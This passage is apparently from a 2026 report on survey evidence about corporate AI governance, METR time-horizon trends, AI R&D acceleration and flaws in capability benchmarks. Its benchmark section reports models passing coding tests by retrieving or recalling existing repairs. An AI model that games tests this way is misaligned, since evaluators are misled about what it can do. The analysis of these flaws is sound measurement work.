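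The 77% in the June survey is therefore the right figure for the claim that adoption outpaces governance, but it describes very large organisations, with an average annual revenue of $14.4 billion and an average workforce of about 33,500. Similarly, 78% of the 500 US technology industry leaders surveyed by EY (2026) said adoption was outpacing their ability to manage the risks.

### Why the surveys disagree

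Other surveys seem to contradict these results and one another. Schellman, a company that audits and certifies firms' AI governance, surveyed 525 US professionals who evaluate, deploy, secure or govern AI (Schellman (2026)). Grant Thornton's *The AI proof gap* (2026), from another accounting and consulting firm, draws on 950 senior business leaders. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled over 600 IT and business professionals in Europe, as reported by Sim, in *Why is The Gap Between AI Deployment and Responsible Governance Growing?* Some of the answers are hard to reconcile at first sight:

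| Question | One survey | Another survey |
|---|---|---|
| Can the firm stop its AI? | 65% can halt an agent immediately (EY) | 21% can halt a system within half an hour (Sim, on ISACA) |
| Would it pass an audit of its AI governance? | 74% believe it would today (Schellman) | 78% lack strong confidence that it would within 90 days (Grant Thornton) |
| Do its controls keep up with adoption? | 58% believe they do (Khaleej Times, on Optro) | 77% say adoption is ahead (IBM) |
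| Does it have a formal AI policy? | 98% do (Neely, on EY) | 74% of small-business owners who use AI do not (The Tribune, on Goldman Sachs) |

Survey answers about stopping AI depend heavily on who is asked. EY surveyed senior leaders at large organisations that use agents. ISACA surveyed a broader group of professionals, 59% of whom didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt a system. Executives may know of a procedure that staff have never seen, or they may be relying on an off switch that nobody has tested. ISACA's figure is probably the better guide to what would happen in an emergency, because the people at work at the time would have to know what to do.

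The two audit results can both be true, because a manager may think the firm would probably pass without being very confident that it would. Grant Thornton also specified an independent audit, which may have made respondents more cautious. Schellman's figures on particular controls are less reassuring. Although 74% thought they could pass an audit, only 57% had a formal governance policy and 44% had procedures for AI incidents.

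The difference in policies is mostly due to company size. The 98% figure comes from US public companies worth over $1 billion, while Goldman Sachs surveyed alumni of its small-business programme. An owner with six employees can tell them in person not to put customers' bank details into a chatbot, so a business without a written policy may still control how its staff use AI. But that owner is unlikely to have an inventory, logs or anyone whose job is to read Microsoft's notices.

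Survey questions about incidents vary even more. In the December survey, 99% of organisations reported at least one problem or near miss with an agent in the past year, but EY included mistakes that firms blocked before they had any effect, and did not measure severity. In EY's September survey, 36% had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects, according to Neely. The second figure is more useful to a firm estimating its risk of real harm. A high count of near misses can be a good sign, because a firm that monitors its agents will notice more of their mistakes.

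### Unapproved use by staff

Employees often use AI tools that their employer has not approved, which is known as shadow AI. This practice weakens every other part of oversight because the tools are missing from the firm's inventory and the firm has no logs of what staff put into them. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company told Vanson Bourne that they upload company information to an AI app, understand the security implications and think blocking access doesn't work.

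The use of unapproved AI tools is common, but nobody can count it exactly because staff have a reason to hide it. In the survey for Avanade, 31% of managers reported unapproved tools in use. Technology executives surveyed by EY thought 52% of AI projects in their departments were running without formal approval or oversight. In the same survey, 45% of respondents reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the past year because employees had used unauthorised AI tools.

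Firms also seem to be getting worse at detecting unapproved AI use. The software company AvePoint and Osterman Research surveyed 750 leaders responsible for data, security or AI, and found that the share of organisations unable to tell whether employees used unapproved AI tools rose from 6.3% to 17.6% in a year. The share unable to tell whether employees used unapproved AI agents was 21.1%, according to IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents*. Part of the rise might come from leaders realising that they had never been able to tell.

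The Swedish business magazine Dagens PS asked just over 400 of its readers about shadow AI, the use of AI tools that a company has not approved. *Sex av tio storbolag har skugg-AI* ("Six in ten large companies have shadow AI") reports that such tools were in use at 60% of companies with more than 250 employees, and that only 32% of companies of all sizes had clear rules that people followed. About 32% of owners and chief executives said that shadow AI occurred or might occur at their company, compared with 52% of managers and specialists. Owners may know less about what their staff do, or they may run smaller companies, where shadow AI is less common. The readers chose to respond, so they are not a random sample of Swedish business, but the gap is a good reason to ask several people in each firm.

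Employees have less reason to hide a tool if they can get it approved quickly, and some firms encourage staff to be open about their use. One of the Swedish respondents holds weekly sessions in which staff explain what they have used AI for. Agents built by employees are harder to monitor, because an agent can act on company systems after its maker has forgotten about it. EY (2025) surveyed 975 top executives and found that two thirds of their companies let employees build or deploy their own agents in some form. Of those companies, 60% had formal organisation-wide policies for this, and half said they lacked a high level of visibility into employees' use of agents.

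### The complaint that reviews are too slow

Many firms complain that oversight slows AI down. OneTrust, which sells governance software, commissioned a survey of 1,200 senior decision-makers at organisations with at least $100 million in revenue. According to EconoTimes, governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project at 96% of these organisations in the previous year. One affected project in a year is not much, though, for a company that may be running dozens. AvePoint's survey gives a better idea of how long the delays last. IDM reports that 86.9% of organisations had delayed generative AI, by almost six months on average, because of concerns about data security and governance.

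The finding that 75% of AI leaders see governance delay AI's actions is compatible with IBM's finding that adoption is outpacing governance. A company with too few reviewers can have both a long queue for approval and many tools that were never submitted for it. The queue may cause some of the unapproved use. In OneTrust's survey, 33% said that employees had used unapproved tools because approved ones were not available quickly enough. Managers seem to want reviews to be both faster and better. In the survey for Avanade, 87% said that AI projects needed faster authorisation, and 91% of those also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control.

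Some delays are also justified. If a review holds back an agent for a month because the agent can read the payroll, the review has worked as intended, but the month still counts as a delay in a survey. None of these figures separates delays that prevented harm from those caused by slow paperwork. However, 92% of companies found problems in formal reviews, which suggests that at least some of the delays were useful.

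In Grant Thornton's survey, 46% of leaders named governance or compliance problems as an organisational cause of disappointing results from AI. Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues* calls these problems "governance or compliance barriers", which suggests too much control, while Grant Thornton itself calls them "governance and compliance failures", which suggests too little. The same result can therefore easily be used to support either complaint.

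In IBM's survey of executives in Europe and the Middle East, 56% said that when AI deployment moved faster than governance, they went ahead within agreed risk limits, IT-Online reports. About a third said they delayed deployment until their governance was ready. Going ahead is sensible if someone has set limits for the system in question, but that may be uncommon for AI agents, since only 37% said their governance was designed to scale with agents.

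A quicker process would probably approve low-risk uses automatically and save the reviewers' time for the rest. IBM proposes something similar, with access limits, logging and stopping controls built into the software so that a committee doesn't have to approve each agent. The companies in its survey that did this reported 16 times as many agents as those relying on manual governance, and 25% fewer incidents. The IBM Institute for Business Value warns that its comparisons show associations, not causes. A company with good engineers might well have more agents and fewer incidents whatever its governance.

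### Who pays for the surveys

Most of the sponsors sell products or services to address the problem they report. IBM and Avanade sell technology and consulting, EY and Grant Thornton sell advice and assurance, and OneTrust, Optro and AvePoint sell governance or risk software. ISACA trains and certifies the kind of specialists its poll suggests firms need. Goldman Sachs is the main exception, although it has an interest in showing that the small businesses in its programme are doing well.

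A commercial interest affects the choice of survey questions and headlines, though it doesn't make the numbers false. Schellman titled its press release "74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI, Only 27% Actually Are". Both numbers are respondents' opinions, because nobody audited the companies. The 27% is the share who described their own governance programme as fully mature, but a firm can pass an audit without a fully mature programme.

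Nearly all the surveys rely on what people say about their own organisations. EY states in its December release that its results are self-reported and unweighted and do not assess whether controls are effective. It also reports that only 6% of organisations could monitor, detect and recover from errors across most or all of their agents. This is a demanding standard, so the figure shouldn't be read as the share of firms with adequate oversight.

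A company's confidence that it can prevent unauthorised access to data through AI is weak evidence that it can. In AvePoint's survey, 82.7% of respondents were very or extremely confident that they could. Yet 72% of the very confident group and 62% of the extremely confident group had experienced such an incident in the past year, according to IDM. Confident firms may find more incidents because they have better detection, but the confidence they reported was in prevention.

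Optimism is less likely to inflate results on a test of knowledge than on a self-assessment. In its 2025 survey, EY asked executives to identify the right controls for five AI risks, and on average only 12% answered correctly. Chief risk officers did no better, at 11%. The test's difficulty is hard to judge without seeing the questions. Still, people who can't identify the right control are poorly placed to judge whether their firm has it, which is a reason to treat the more optimistic self-assessments with caution.

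Surveys by several sponsors, using different samples, found that formal policies are more common than working controls at large companies, that staff use unapproved tools, and that many firms can't see all their AI agents. These are the best-supported survey findings, but the data don't support a precise figure for any of them. An independent survey that asked for proof, such as the date of the last test or a copy of the inventory, would provide better evidence than more opinion surveys.

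### Whether firms follow AI progress

The published results of these surveys are mostly about how firms control the AI they already use. They contain much less about whether anyone at the firm follows what new models can do. In IBM's survey of technology executives, 71% gave the availability of better models as their main reason for retiring or replacing a model, which is indirect evidence that technology departments at very large companies notice when a better model arrives. They might learn this from their own tests or from a supplier's salesperson. But firms need to know about more than better models for their current tasks, and they could learn the rest from public sources if someone had the job of reading them.

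Agents can do things that the chatbots of a few years ago could not. In EY's September survey, 91% of companies were piloting or deploying agents, so they knew about the new capability. But roughly half of those companies had not updated their governance for the risks that agents bring, according to Neely.

The most direct evidence comes from comments in the Swedish survey. Several respondents wrote that AI was moving so fast that it was hard to keep up, and some were holding off until it reached a plateau (Dagens PS). These comments don't show how common the problem is, but a survey could measure this with a few factual questions, such as which model runs the firm's main AI tool, when that model last changed, and what the firm learned about its new abilities before staff began to use it. Waiting for a plateau is risky because suppliers keep adding AI to products the firm already has, and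 employees can open a chatbot without asking anyone.

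## How fast the most capable models are improving

In March 2023, the best AI model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about four minutes. By February 2026, the best model could do the same on tasks that take about twelve hours. Both estimates come from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On its tests, the length of task that a frontier model can handle has doubled roughly every four months since 2023. Progress has been slower on the work that developers give their own AI agents, at least for users who need an agent to succeed most of the time.

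### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed it because benchmarks saturate quickly (the best models soon score too high for the test to separate them) and nobody had a good way to compare a model from 2019 with one from 2025. METR's procedure has five steps:

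1. Researchers collect tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is to pick the shell script from four file names. In a task of 56 minutes, the person or model writes a program to convert data files and has to work out the rules from examples. In one of eight hours, they make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.
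2. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt distorts less than the ordinary kind. If it has no reliable time for a task, a researcher or expert estimates one.
3. The model attempts each task several times, inside a harness that supplies its tools. Each attempt counts as a pass or a failure.
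4. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. It gives less weight to each task in a large family, so that 20 similar puzzles don't dominate the result.
5. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

The curve is a logistic one:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The task length at which *p* is 80% is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

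Suppose a model passes 75% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is two hours. A 30-minute task is a quarter of that, and a pass rate of 75% requires (1/4)^*β* to equal 1/3, so *β* is about 0.79. The 80% horizon is therefore 120 × (1/4)^(1/0.79), or about 21 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar drop in real models, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The 80% horizon is more relevant for most business uses, since few firms would keep a tool that failed half the time.

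A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, since models usually finish a task several times faster than a person. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker with its latest results, reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, as a freelancer might be, rather than from staff who know the code.

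### From four minutes to twelve hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from that update.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
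| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | not reliable |

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its software had penalized steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so the mistake had lengthened the horizons of recent models. In an analysis later that month, METR (2026) estimated that the correction shortened those horizons by up to 20%. The January figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are therefore probably somewhat high, while the twelve-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 already includes the correction.

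That twelve-hour figure is still very uncertain. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it passes, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest in the suite. The estimate depends most on the choice of tasks. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a few tasks in which the model has to optimise machine-learning code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and the model does well on such work generally.

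Easy tasks can also distort the result. Models occasionally fail tasks that take a person a few minutes, and these failures flatten the fitted curve. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Several other reasonable methods also lowered 50% horizons and raised 80% ones.

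The human completion times are another weakness. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. About 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The last row of the table therefore shows that the model exceeded the range these tasks can reliably measure, but not by how much.

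### Three months, four months or seven

Estimates of the horizon's doubling time range from about three months to seven, and all of them come from METR's data. They differ in which models and tasks METR included:

| Doubling time | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days (7 months) | 2019 to early 2025 | original 170 |
| 196 days (6½ months) | 2019 to late 2025 | new 228, with old estimates for the three earliest models |
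| 131 days (a little over 4 months) | 2023 to late 2025 | new 228 |
| 89 days (3 months) | 2024 to late 2025 | new 228 |

Over a year, the horizon would grow about 17-fold with a doubling time of 89 days, 7-fold with 131 days and less than 4-fold with 196 or 207 days.

The seven-month figure is out of date as a description of recent progress, because it is an average over a period that includes GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues already suspected in March 2025 that the trend had sped up in 2024. The weakness of the 89-day figure is that it depends on less than two years of models. The new tasks also shortened it considerably, since the old ones gave 109 days for the same period. They reduced the doubling time since 2023 as well, from 165 days to 131, because they lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 from that year by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's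 by 55%. METR thinks that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The March correction should lengthen the 89-day figure somewhat, because it shortened the horizons of recent models.

The most defensible estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is about four months. As a simple check, the horizon grew about 200-fold in just under three years between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the first and last models with usable estimates, which is one doubling every four and a half months. The doubling time would be about five and a half months if the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was only five hours, and about three and a half months if it was 66 hours. Even a very poor measurement of the latest model has a modest effect on a trend that covers so many doublings. But the same uncertainty makes it nearly impossible to tell from a single new model whether progress has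 just sped up.

These rates apply to software work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) made a less precise comparison that included self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. It found that horizons rose along similar exponential trends but from very different levels, so a firm can't infer from a twelve-hour horizon in programming that a model can handle twelve hours of bookkeeping.

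### One score from many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare pupils who sat different exams. METR's curve comes from the same family of statistical models. The main difference, as Kwa and colleagues note, is that METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, while item response theory infers difficulty from the test results.

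A model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

The factor *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the published scores.

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a middle model scores 90%. On a hard benchmark, the middle model scores 10% and the newest scores 50%. With *a* set to 1, a score of 50% means the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and 90% means its capability is 2.2 units higher than the difficulty. The middle model is therefore 2.2 units above the old one, and the newest is 2.2 units above the middle one. This puts the old and newest models 4.4 units apart, although they never took the same test. Such an index can keep rising after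 a benchmark saturates, as long as someone adds harder ones.

Epoch rescales these units so that GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch's Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, 13 months after GPT-5, scored 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out to about 15 points a year.

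A point on the index has no everyday meaning, but analysts have found a rough way to convert points into METR's time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, notes that about five points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR measured. By that rule, 16 points in 13 months is a doubling about every four months. This agrees with METR's trend, which is encouraging because the index includes models that METR's suite could no longer measure. But the conversion comes from METR's earlier results, so the two measures aren't fully independent.

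A single score also hides differences between kinds of work. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A firm that used the overall score to choose between the two for writing software would have picked the one that scored lower at that work.

The lead changes hands often. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier, and Claude Mythos Preview overtook Claude Opus 4.6 within another few months. In September 2026, first and third place were four points apart, or about three months of progress. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had replaced the top two. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by a commentator who writes as thezvi, reports that the benchmarking company Artificial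 Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first at its most expensive setting and level with its rivals one setting lower. In his reading of early users' reactions, most were unhappy with GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants, a fault that none of these indices would detect.

### Whether progress is speeding up

The trend in public models may lag behind what developers have internally. Anthropic had set a threshold, the point at which its models speed up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it reported that it did not believe its models had reached that point, and it invited METR to examine the claim. That autumn, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research.

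METR's best estimate, by contrast, was that by October 2025 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on abilities that are easy to test. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of a podcast on AI risk. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same.) METR's evidence included the test scores of three internal models stronger than any on sale. The scores of Anthropic's models rose about twice as fast from around that October.

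In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace of improvement was steady apart from one jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Businesses adopting AI are in that position because they can't test models that developers keep for internal use.

The cause of the acceleration is more disputed than the acceleration itself. METR attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI and ruled out computing power as the cause. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, found that higher spending and other inputs could account for much of it. Readers can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic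 said it did this because the material could help other developers move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said the size of the effect was hard to pin down, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Anthropic's August statement is therefore weak evidence that progress remains slow, although METR has not refuted it outright. A speed-up of 1.3 times is within METR's range and would leave the company well short of its threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, however, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

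### Slower change in real work

Most of these measures rely on tasks with a clear test of success. OpenAI and Google have recently published success rates for the work their own staff give to AI agents. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that between March and October agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Success rates also varied greatly by type of work: 79% for monitoring the training of a model, 35% for launching it, and 25% for writing code to run finished models for users.

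Naam converted the companies' figures into time horizons and found that, at 80% success, the horizon was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for tasks that failed because the instructions were ambiguous, the problem had no solution or a tool broke. Estimates on METR's scale, extended to the newest models using the ECI, were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon had grown much more slowly since June than METR's trend predicts, so the gap was widening.

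METR's formula helps to show how the same data can look both fast and slow. Treat all the tasks in OpenAI's two groups as if they took about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale. A logistic curve through the success rates then gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
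| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's pace, while the 80% horizon hardly changes. Agents became much more likely to finish long tasks, but their success rate fell less steeply with task length than before, so the curve implies little improvement on short tasks. This calculation is rough because each curve is based on only two points and the 80% horizon is far below the shortest task in either group. The 80% horizon is close to Naam's 16 minutes, though his figure includes the adjustment. If the pattern holds, a firm could give agents longer jobs every few months and still have to check the short ones.

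Part of the gap between tests and real work comes from which people are timed to measure a job's length. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's programming jobs to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A job that counts as two hours on METR's scale might therefore take an experienced employee 20 minutes or less. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, this difference could shrink the 33-fold gap to between two- and seven-fold. OpenAI's researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down.

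The rest probably reflects how messy real work is. Kwa and colleagues scored METR's tasks for "messiness", using criteria such as whether the situation changes during the task, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But performance on the messier tasks was improving at a similar rate, so the finding is evidence that models perform worse in real work, not that they are improving more slowly at it.

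In November 2026, METR presented a new round of evaluations relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason for this uneven progress is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but less well where success is hard to define or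 takes months to confirm.

### How well specialists foresaw the pace

People who study AI closely have tended to underestimate its progress on tests. In January 2026 a researcher who now works at METR published forecasts for the year. Within weeks, she thought her predictions for software engineering were "much too conservative", as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up at Anthropic, according to thezvi, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR's central estimate is right, Greenblatt's forecast was too low, since even the bottom of METR's range is close to the top of his.

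Extrapolation has also proved too cautious so far. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and projected that models would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of twelve hours, just under four doublings short of that. If the horizon doubled every four months, models would reach one working month around the middle of 2027, and even at seven months per doubling they would reach it in the spring of 2028. METR could not confirm a horizon that long with the task suite it used for Claude Opus 4.6, because the suite has no task longer than 30 hours.

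Forecasts of what models would do in practice look less cautious. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, projected that models would by now complete software tasks several months long, on a scale like METR's. Naam calculates that this is more than 100 times the length of the research tasks that AI handles at OpenAI and Google, though its authors had warned that test times and real working times could differ greatly, and they have since revised their forecasts. However, thezvi puts METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. Both comparisons can be right, because the first is about whole tasks that an agent finishes alone at least 80% of the time, while the second is about how quickly test scores rise when researchers use agents that still often fail.

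## Why capability tests can mislead

The growth rates in the last section are based on test scores, which can be too low or too high. A correct solution can be marked wrong because the task is faulty, and a model can pass a task it could not otherwise have solved if the answer has leaked. During 2026, evaluators found such problems in several of the best-known tests, often by reading records of what the models had done.

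### Saturation

FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems written by experts, and the hardest take a researcher in the field several days. The best score on Tier 4, its top level, was about 5% in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

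Tier 4 now has 43 problems, and Epoch leaves two public ones out of its scores, so 97.6% means 40 of 41 correct. Another model with 39 correct answers would score 2.4 points lower because of a single problem, which could easily be luck. A much better model could get only one more problem right.

The 5% and the 97.6% also come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that scores then rose across the board. This rise suggests that the errors had penalised correct answers. But 19 faulty problems out of 50 could have lowered a score by at most 38 percentage points, so most of the rise from 5% to 97.6% was real.

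The obvious remedy is a harder test. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham writes that benchmarks have usually been text-only, easy to mark, a few hours' work for an expert, and hard enough that experts still beat AI. He thinks designers now have to give up at least one of these features, which takes more time and money. His colleagues tried using pictures. They showed models the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked which step of the manual first used each part. The top models scored around 40%.

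In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom dropped the requirement that humans can do the tasks. They chose 68 conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026 and gave each AI $300 per problem to write a proof or disproof that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four AIs solved none. For now, the test can't separate those four, as a saturated test couldn't, but because it is too hard rather than too easy.

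### Faulty and leaked tasks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source software projects. A model gets the code and a description of a bug, and it passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests. Programmers wrote those tests to check one particular repair, so a different but correct repair may fail. In one task, the tests call a function named "get_annotation", which does not appear in the description.

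OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and found serious faults in 82 of them, or 59.4% (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each audited task. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. But the 82 faulty tasks are still 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed those 82 and solved all the rest would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

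The answers had also leaked into training data, since developers train models on the same public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description left out, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes in its written reasoning.

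OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. When OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27% of the 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34% broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% are broken and retracts the recommendation. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

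If every broken task rejected correct work, no model could score much above 70%. Some models do, so some broken tasks must be passable. The hidden tests may sometimes check too little and accept incomplete repairs. Models may also have found the existing answers during the test. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, cites research by Cursor, which sells a coding tool and has its own model. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing repair in 63% of its successes. When Cursor blocked access to the answers, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

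Retrieved answers made up 63% of the model's score, or about 55 of its 87 points, but the score fell only 14 points without them. The model could apparently pass most of those tasks without retrieving the answers, either by solving them or by remembering the answers from training.

Keeping tasks private is the main remedy for leaks, and comparing scores on two private portions of a test can help show whether one has leaked. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4, while Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. A leak would normally lead to a higher score on the problems OpenAI could see, and the difference was not statistically significant, so these results give no sign that access had helped.

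### The harness

The harness, the software around a model in a test, can matter more than the model's own settings. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published these scores on the same day:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
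|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for the model. These keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations, so it can reuse earlier work. The model scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The run that scored 99.9% was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7%.

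Both results are valid. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter measures what a model can do with its developer's own setup. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. Many press reports compared Astra's 99.9% on the adapter with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage made this mistake. The fair comparison is between the two models' scores on the standard harness, 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large gain.

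Sol's low score was also partly due to its harness. In July, OpenAI tripled the model's score on the benchmark by changing two settings (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). ARC Prize now publishes the results from both harnesses and labels them.

### Too few long tasks

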